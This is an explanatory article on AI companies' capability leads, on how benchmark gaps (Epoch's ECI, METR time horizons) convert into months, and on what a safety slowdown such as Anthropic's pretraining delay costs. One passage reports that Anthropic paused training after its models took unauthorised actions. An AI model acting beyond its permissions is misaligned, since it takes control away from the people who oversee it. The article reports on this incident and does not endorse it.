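# How much of its lead a leading AI company could spend on a slowdown, and why that lead is hard to measure

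## What does it mean for an AI company to have a lead and to spend it?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would wait until January to begin pretraining its next model. It had planned to begin in November, and the delay will last at least six weeks. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a significant concession, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. What did Anthropic give up, and how would anyone outside the company know?

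Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies whose best models are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It competes with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. A developer's lead is its head start over its competitors. Delays can shrink it. Pretraining, for example, is the long and expensive first stage of building a large language model, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. A developer that starts pretraining late will, other things being equal, finish late, while its competitors carry on. A developer spends its lead when it lets competitors close part of the gap in return for time to make its own systems safer. A company that wants to stay ahead can therefore be cautious on its own only as long as its lead lasts.

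Outsiders have little evidence of how much of its lead a company uses in a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter piece critical of Anthropic, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But even certified dates would show only the length of the delay. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead and more than all of a one-month lead, so the share of the lead used depends on how far behind the competitors are.

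### The units of a lead

A company can lead in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. It can also lead in computing power, measured by counting chips, or in customers or revenue. A lead in months is the time between two developers reaching the same level of capability.

To compare a company's lead with the length of a slowdown, the lead has to be measured in time. A company that is five points ahead on some index can't tell from that alone whether its lead would cover a six-week slowdown. It also needs to know how fast its rival is gaining. A five-point lead is four months if the rival gains fifteen points a year, and two months if it gains thirty.

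Computing power is a misleading measure of a lead for a different reason. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. A developer that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses less ground than the share suggests. If frontier developers quadruple their training compute every year, they double it every six months, so a company that gives up half of its compute falls back to the level it had six months earlier.

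Customers are an even poorer guide to a company's lead in capability. A company can keep them with a model that is no longer the best, or lose them while it has a better model it hasn't released. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The word "commercial" matters because a commercial lead can shrink while the lead in capability stays the same.

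### Pacing alone and pacing together

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, and a pause is pacing that stops this growth for a time. Amodei (2026) uses the term more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, excluding pauses. Under his definition, training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align their models (bring the models' behaviour into line with human values and intentions) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

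Some advocates want AI companies to slow down from a speed that nobody has reached yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. He also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A company's lead shrinks whenever it moves more slowly than its rival, whatever its own past speed. If AI systems that help to build their successors triple the rival's rate of progress, a company that only doubles its own is pacing, and it is losing its lead even though it is moving faster than ever before.

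How long a company can slow down depends on its lead over the closest competitor that the slowdown does not bind. If the company slows alone, that competitor is the next company behind it, very likely another American one. If the leading American companies slow together, it is the closest developer outside their agreement, which most commentators take to be Chinese. These two leads differ considerably in size. WPXI reports that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

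Suppose American company A leads two other American companies, B and C, by two and three months, and the best Chinese developer by seven months.

| Who slows down | Nearest rival | Time until the rival draws level with A, if the slowed companies stop | The same, if they go on at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | B | 2 months | 4 months |
| A and B | C | 3 months | 6 months |
| A, B and C | The Chinese developer | 7 months | 14 months |

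In general, if the lead is *L* months and the slowed companies keep a fraction *s* of their normal speed, a rival at full speed catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. A slowdown to half speed can therefore last twice as long as a full stop, but it delays A's work by the same amount. After four months at half speed, A is two months behind its own schedule, as it would be after a two-month stop. This assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. A follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does, which would increase every figure in the table.

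Companies that join a slowdown can't all stop for the same length of time before a competitor passes them. If all three American companies stop, the Chinese developer passes C after four months, when it is still three months behind A. A also keeps its two-month lead over B, since both have stopped. The joint slowdown therefore spends the lead that the American companies share over China but not A's lead over the other two, which is a large part of its appeal to the leading company. If C alone refuses to join, A can stop for only three months before C catches up, rather than the seven months it would have before the Chinese developer did.

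The consequences of the outsider catching up depend partly on how it publishes its models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Once released, the model can't be recalled. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear this from China, where open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

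### Three ways of slowing down

A company can stop training, move computing power and staff away from capability research, or hold back a finished model. News reports often don't distinguish between these. According to Tech Trenches, every outlet ran the headline "Anthropic delays its next AI model" on 30 November. That headline could describe a company that had stopped training or one that was withholding a finished model.

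Stopping training gives up capability lead most directly. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already done this once in 2026, pausing the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. A company that stops training for a month usually loses a little less than a month of lead, because other research continues. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his second essay that smaller-scale work continues during the pretraining delay and will make up for some of it, though by no means all. A six-week pretraining delay therefore loses somewhat less than six weeks of lead, and only Anthropic's own researchers could say how much less.

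What a company gives up when it moves resources depends on where they come from. In August OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models, and the technology journalist Heath (2026) reported that this added roughly 20 percent to the computing power of the model runs being monitored, which is less than 20 percent of all internal use. The added monitoring slowed OpenAI's work on capabilities if those chips would otherwise have run experiments, and reduced its sales if they would have served customers. The same applies to staff. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The first move delayed new product features, and the second delayed the next model.

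A company can also shift computing power from research to serving customers. This slows capability growth too, but it brings in revenue without improving safety. From outside, a company whose models improve more slowly for this reason looks much like one that is being careful.

A release delay, in which a company holds back a finished model, gives up sales. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing because it does not slow the growth of capabilities. The company's own researchers can still use the model. Late in 2024, SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished its large Claude 3.5 Opus model, kept it private, and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's outputs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays the claim, alongside a Bloomberg report that the Opus timetable had simply slipped. If SemiAnalysis was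 right, the model was advancing Anthropic's development even though it was unreleased. A release delay may even protect a capability lead, since followers have less to copy. It slows capability growth only indirectly, through the loss of revenue that would have paid for chips.

A company does slow itself down, however, if it withholds a new model from its own staff, because developers now use their best models to do research. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model for further testing, and it plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses new models to improve their successors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Unlike a release delay, the 14-day wait would reduce the company's capability lead, though only slightly.

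### Reasons to spend a lead and reasons to keep it

The case for spending a lead rests on what a developer could do with the time. In his September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, lists some uses for the time: better methods for seeing what goes on inside a model, practice for independent auditors, stronger controls on what models can do, and thorough investigations of individual incidents. A developer could also improve its security against model theft, which was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for its own delay.

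Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if companies used the time well. He estimates that American companies lead Chinese models by six to twelve months, so even spending all of that shared lead would provide at most the low end of that range. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to lengthen the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and strengthening protection against model theft. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead could provide, and concludes that the United States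 probably needs an agreement with China.

The first argument against spending a lead is financial. Axios links roughly 40 percent of the stock market to the AI narrative. Heath found it hard to imagine that a listed company could hold up its largest training run, as OpenAI did in August, without a strong reaction from investors. Anthropic, newly listed, then announced its six-week delay, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcome caution, but investors clearly did not punish the delay.

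A separate objection to slowing down concerns national advantage. Amodei shares it and will not support a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies. The objection that a rival would be less careful may be the hardest to answer, because it is itself an argument about safety. A company that believes it is more careful than the next one has reason to think the world is safer while it stays ahead, and every company can believe this of itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that a company slowing alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the companies therefore want a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing at once. The employees in her title had signed a petition for the tools to pace AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

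Axios describes the position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects this description in a comment that thezvi reprints. He argues that the danger is now great enough to make stopping rational for a single company, and that one company's stopping makes it easier for others to follow. If he is right, the size of a company's lead doesn't limit how cautious it should be, because it should stop even if that means losing the lead. Irving adds that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. In August thezvi disagreed with him, but much less confidently than two weeks earlier.

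## How is a gap in test scores turned into months?

Test results come in points, percentages or minutes, and an analyst can convert a difference between them into a lead in months in two ways. In date matching, the analyst finds the date when the leader first had the score that the follower has just reached. The time between the two dates is the follower's date-matched lag. In slope conversion, the analyst divides the score gap (the difference between the two developers' scores at one date) by the number of points that the best models gain in a year.

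One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives it 157.33 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with 158.55 points. Kimi K3's date-matched lag behind the American companies is therefore the 133 days between the two releases, or 4.4 months.

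Slope conversion divides the gap in scores by the rate at which the best scores rise. On the day Kimi K3 came out, the best American score was 162.48 points, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 5.15 points above Kimi K3's. Epoch finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing 5.15 by 14 gives 0.37 years, which is again 4.4 months.

The two methods must agree if the leader improves at a constant rate, because a leader that gains *r* points a year and is now *G* points ahead had the follower's present score *G*/*r* years ago. Real companies' scores jump on release days and stay flat in between. Kimi K3's two figures agree partly by luck, because the jumps cause two errors that roughly cancel. GPT-5.4 Pro overshot Kimi K3's score by 1.2 points. A leader improving steadily would have passed Kimi K3's score about a month earlier, so the date-matched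 lag is about a month too short. But no American company improved on Fable 5 in the five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, which makes the lag about five weeks too long.

### When the two methods disagree

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. It has 149.97 points in Epoch's September 2026 table, almost the same as the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out 109 days earlier. Anthropic was therefore 3.6 months behind OpenAI by date matching. But OpenAI had barely improved on GPT-5's score by November, when its best model was GPT-5 Pro with 150.29 points. Slope conversion turns the 0.32-point gap between GPT-5 Pro and Opus 4.5 into eight days.

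Seventeen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.07 points. The score gap rose to 5.1 points, and the lead calculated by slope conversion rose to 4.4 months. OpenAI can't have done four months of extra research in seventeen days. Presumably, either it was already well ahead of its public score in November or Anthropic had been lucky in its timing, and slope conversion showed neither. Such swings are common because the model in first place changes so often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since early 2024 the median top model has held first place on the ECI for about seven weeks.

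Date matching, by contrast, can't measure a gap until the follower reaches the leader's score. On the day GPT-5.2 Pro came out, Anthropic had not yet reached a score of 155.07, so there was no second date to count to. Until Anthropic got there, an analyst could say only that its lag at that level was at least the number of days since the release. A leader deciding on a slowdown wants to know how long its present advantage will last, but date matching can only measure how long an earlier advantage lasted.

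Even after the follower has caught up, a tiny difference in scores can greatly change the measured lag. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 56 days after GPT-5.2 Pro, and scored 154.98 points, less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, beat GPT-5.2 Pro's score on 16 April, 126 days after GPT-5.2 Pro's release. The lag is under two months if Opus 4.6 is counted as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, and more than four months if it isn't.

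### How Epoch builds its index

Both methods need a scale that covers old and new models, and no single benchmark provides one for long. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer distinguish between them. The ECI solves this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a statistical model similar to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

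Epoch joins the tests by using models that have taken several of them. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78 percent on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Epoch can infer how much harder FrontierMath is from this and many similar pairs of scores. It can then compare a weak model that has taken only the mock AIME with a strong one that has taken only FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, funded the paper and contributed researchers to it, though Epoch holds all rights to the index.

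Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the model. Each AI model *m* has a capability *C*, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. As capability rises above the difficulty, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 percent, and the slope determines how fast it rises. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the results. It includes a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10 and 90 percent, because it is hard to judge a model's capability from scores near 0 or 100 percent.

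How much an ECI point changes a model's score on a test depends heavily on the test's slope. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems). Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. Near the middle of the curve, a lead of two ECI points corresponds to a lead of about ten percentage points on ARC-AGI and four on WeirdML.

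The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and warns that a score means nothing without another to compare it with. A score of 165 does not mean ten percent more capability than 150, and the scale has no maximum. The choice of scale doesn't affect the conversion into months. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the score gap and the yearly gain would both double, and the lead in months would stay the same.

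A more serious question is whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by comparing the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. It argues that the spacing on both scales comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. This objection counts against slope conversion, which applies a rate measured over the past two years to a gap at the very top. It doesn't affect date matching, which uses only the order of the models, so changing the spacing without changing the order would leave the lags the same.

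### Two points between OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch scored Fable 5.1 at 165 and Astra at 167. Estimating how far ahead OpenAI was means converting that two-point gap into months.

At Epoch's current trend of 14 points a year, a two-point gap is a seventh of a year, or 1.7 months. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the trend at about 15 points a year, which makes the gap 1.6 months. Epoch's trend line, fitted before either model had a score, passes 165 in the last days of August and 167 around 17 October. OpenAI's lead of 1.7 months is the time the frontier as a whole would normally take to gain those two points.

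This calculation doesn't use the two days between the releases. Models released in the same week can be months apart in capability, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were level despite being released months apart. Date matching gives an odd result here. OpenAI's best public score before Astra was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, so Anthropic reached 165 two days before OpenAI did, which made OpenAI the follower at that level. At 167, date matching could not give a lag until Anthropic had a model that good.

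A gap of two points is weak evidence of a lead, because Epoch's scores can move by more than that without any change in the models. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift because of tests that other models took. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported ECI scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By 1 September, Epoch's table had Opus 5 at 161.6, Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone from first of the three to last, and Opus 5 had gained 2.6 points, which is more than two months of frontier progress at 0.8 or 0.9 months per point. A revision of that size could erase Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 or double it.

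Epoch also publishes a 90 percent interval for each model, a range that it thinks very probably contains the true score. For Fable 5 this runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of about five and a half months at 14 points a year. Some of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks and is shared by all the models tested on them, so the gap between two models is probably known more precisely than either score. But it would have to be known much more precisely to distinguish a lead of 1.7 months from no lead.

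### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. It collects tasks, mostly in software and related technical work, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It has AI models attempt the same tasks many times. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

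The curve has the same S shape as Epoch's, but Epoch infers a task's difficulty from the scores of AI models, while METR bases it on how long the task takes a person. If a model has a time horizon of four hours, it fails half the tasks that take a person four hours, so it can't be trusted with them. The four hours refers to the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner. At a stricter success rate, the horizon is far shorter. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an independent forecast, predicted that Claude Opus 4.7 would have a horizon of 18.8 hours at 50 percent and 2.6 hours at 80 percent. It also notes that very few of METR's tasks take a person longer than 16 hours, so METR has few tasks suitable for measuring the newest models.

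Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the gap between two models is best expressed as a ratio. Going from one hour to two has taken about as long as going from two hours to four. To turn a gap into time, an analyst works out how many doublings separate the two horizons and multiplies by the time that one doubling takes:

lead = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon).

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, lists a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The second is 1.5 times the first, a gap of 0.58 doublings. The paper also gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend begins: 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the full series since 2019. The same gap therefore converts to 52, 76 or 114 days.

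None of these figures is Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and OpenAI kept working in the meantime. A fairer comparison is between Opus 4.5's horizon and the one OpenAI would have reached by 24 November if it had kept to the trend after releasing GPT-5.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Value of the 0.58 doublings | GPT-5's horizon carried forward 109 days | Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) against that trend |
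|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 52 days | 500 minutes | 57 days behind |
| 2023 | 131 days | 76 days | 381 minutes | 33 days behind |
| 2019 | 196 days | 114 days | 315 minutes | 5 days ahead |

The same two measurements can therefore mean that Anthropic was two months behind the pace GPT-5 had set or slightly ahead of it, depending only on the starting year chosen for the trend. The measurements are also uncertain. METR's confidence intervals for the two models overlap, so its data don't firmly establish that Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The gap would shrink from 0.58 doublings to 0.26 if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20 percent and left GPT-5's unchanged, but it would stay the same if both figures fell by the same percentage.

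The ECI offers a rough check on the doubling times. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. The rule fits the general trend but not every model. Based on their time horizons, Opus 4.5 should be about three ECI points above GPT-5, but Epoch scores them level.

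### The same gap at different speeds

The same score gap equals fewer months when progress is faster, and progress has sped up. Epoch finds that the best models without extended reasoning, which led the field until late 2024, improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 would be a lead of four months rather than 1.7. If the rate of progress doubled again, to 28 points a year, the same gap would be a lead of less than four weeks.

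The gap in scores can also grow while the lead in months stays the same. Suppose a follower stays exactly two months behind while both companies speed up from 14 to 28 points a year. The score gap between them doubles, from 2.3 points to 4.7, and the leader will appear to pull away on charts of benchmark results.

When the speed of progress changes, the time since the leader had the follower's current score also stops being a reliable guide to how soon the follower will reach the leader's current score. The leading American companies took 4.4 months to get from Kimi K3's level to the level they had when Kimi K3 came out. If Moonshot improved at 14 points a year, it would need about as long to cover the same distance, but at 28 points a year it would need only 2.2 months. A date-matched lag reflects the leader's past speed, but a company planning a slowdown needs to know the follower's future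 speed, which may be quite different.

Even for the recent past, it isn't obvious whose rate of progress to use. Epoch's 14 points a year is the rate for the best model from any company. Anthropic's best score rose from 150 to 165 between November 2025 and September 2026, a rate of 19 or 20 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would close the two-point gap to Astra in 1.2 months rather than 1.7. But this overstates Anthropic's speed, because it is measured from a month when the company was behind. Measuring from May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 scored 143, gives about 17 points a year and 1.4 months.

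The acceleration may not be entirely real. The forum post on the y-axis suggests that the jump in 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons, could be an artefact of measurement, since people design benchmarks with the current models in mind. If so, recent points are easier to gain than older ones were. That would inflate both the gap between two current models and the current yearly gain, so the lead in months would still be roughly right as long as both figures came from the same period. On the ECI, dividing a gap from 2026 by a rate from 2023 would more than double the calculated lead.

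## How far ahead are the leading companies on the latest estimates?

When a rival company's model beats the top score on the ECI, the previous leader's time in first place is also the rival's date-matched lag. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed first for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at little more than three months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, The Decoder reports. That is about once every seven weeks, slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay.

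A company can lead for longer than any one of its models if it beats its own record. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1-mini as the record holder from September 2024 and o1 from December. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 on 31 March 2025, so OpenAI had led for six and a half months with two models that each held the record for about three months. Google then led for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3.

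### The American companies in late 2026

OpenAI led Anthropic by about 1.7 months on the ECI in early September, but there was no lead on the Intelligence Index, another score that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that publishes the index, gave 53 points to both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released new flagship models since. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Part of the rise from 53 to 65 comes from a change in Artificial Analysis's methodology between the two scores. Only scores from the same version of the index are comparable. aicentral's *A week of new models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on an older version in April, seven points more than the stronger Astra got in September.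 METR also has too few long tasks to settle how the models rank.

Each of the three companies led on at least one test at some point in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, against 65.5 for OpenAI's Astra and 61.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3, so one release took Anthropic from about nine points behind Astra to about four points ahead. Gemini 4 Carbon led on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, with 53.9 percent to Fable 5.2's 51.4 and Astra's 41.4.

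OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims a record on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, with 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 more than the first Astra. If those figures are right, Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, was still about 0.3 points below the first Astra, OpenAI's September model, which puts Anthropic at least two months behind on that test. On FrontierSWE v2, however, Fable 5.2 had already passed the first Astra. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so its announcement is weak evidence of an overall lead.

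Google's position has changed the most. In April its best model was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the top score. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI (which it lists as SpaceXAI) and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. By late November Google was ahead of every Chinese developer again. A company that used the September ranking to decide which rivals could overtake it during a slowdown would have overlooked Google.

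Meta was third in September. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, compared with 53 for the two leaders on the same version of the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 50, so Meta was at most about three months behind Anthropic. In late November, Tom's Hardware still placed Meta above the Chinese developers. It did not name xAI, which was fourth in September, among the companies ahead of China.

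### Chinese models on general tests

Most estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones, and estimates for a single model can vary that much. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report, as quoted by aicentral, puts it three to six months behind.

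CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It found the model closest to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had compared its model with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were less than three months old. CAISI agreed that it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. DeepSeek has an interest in the result because it wants people to use its model, and The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. CAISI finds that the gap is widening, while the Intelligence Index shows it roughly constant.

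Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that the model matched a Western model from February on the Intelligence Index, a lag of about four months. The article argues that the true lag is probably longer. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had found that earlier Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret.

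GLM-5.2 had mixed results on private tests. It was seven months behind on WeirdML and a year behind on SimpleBench, which tests common sense with trick questions. But it beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5 on a new exam of office work, which Artificial Analysis published after GLM-5.2's release. Tveit Ihle concludes that the American lead is holding steady. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thinks one could argue for a lag of four to seven months, but only by ignoring the model's missing features, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks and Anthropic's more advanced Mythos models.

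That month, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he expected Chinese developers to match the current frontier by early 2027, which implies a lag of seven months or more. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it would not take that long.

Other general estimates fall in the same range. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months, and in May 2026 it put open-weight models about four months behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to eight months. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, says only that American models are "at least several months ahead" and calls such estimates uncertain. It argues that tighter controls on chip exports, together with measures against copying, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That forecast depends on policies Anthropic wants adopted, so it doesn't show how much lead American companies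 could use today.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reached a very different conclusion in April 2026. It found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today. Models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 percent.

When Kimi K3 came out in July, a 3.3 percent margin on the ECI corresponded to a lead of 4.4 months, so the 2.7 percent margin doesn't show that Chinese developers are only days or weeks behind. Stanford's finding that the lead has switched between the United States and China is harder to reconcile with CAISI's account of a widening gap.

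### Chinese and open-weight models on cybersecurity

Several of the most cited estimates cover only cybersecurity, where the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that the four-month and seven-month figures come from two kinds of test.

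The shorter lag comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, putting it about seven months behind. AISI treats the seven-month estimate as weaker evidence because its tests used few simulated networks.

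Two other studies give similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an April estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The firm applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag was equal to one doubling, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. On this scale, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

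Barry and AISI used different tests, so his figure is not evidence that the gap has grown since AISI's estimate in July. It is also not an estimate of the general gap, although Tom's Hardware presents it as a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Kimi K3: first place and months behind

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in one ranking in July 2026 but was months behind in others. Within hours of its launch, it led the coding leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare two models' work without knowing which is which. NDTV reports that no Chinese model had done so before. PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026) specifies that the ranking was for front-end coding, or building the parts of websites and apps that users see.

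In the same week, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Fable 5 and two behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the ECI, it was 4.4 months behind the American companies. GLM-5.2 was a milder case of the same pattern. In early July it ranked second on Arena's front-end ranking but fifth on the Intelligence Index, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

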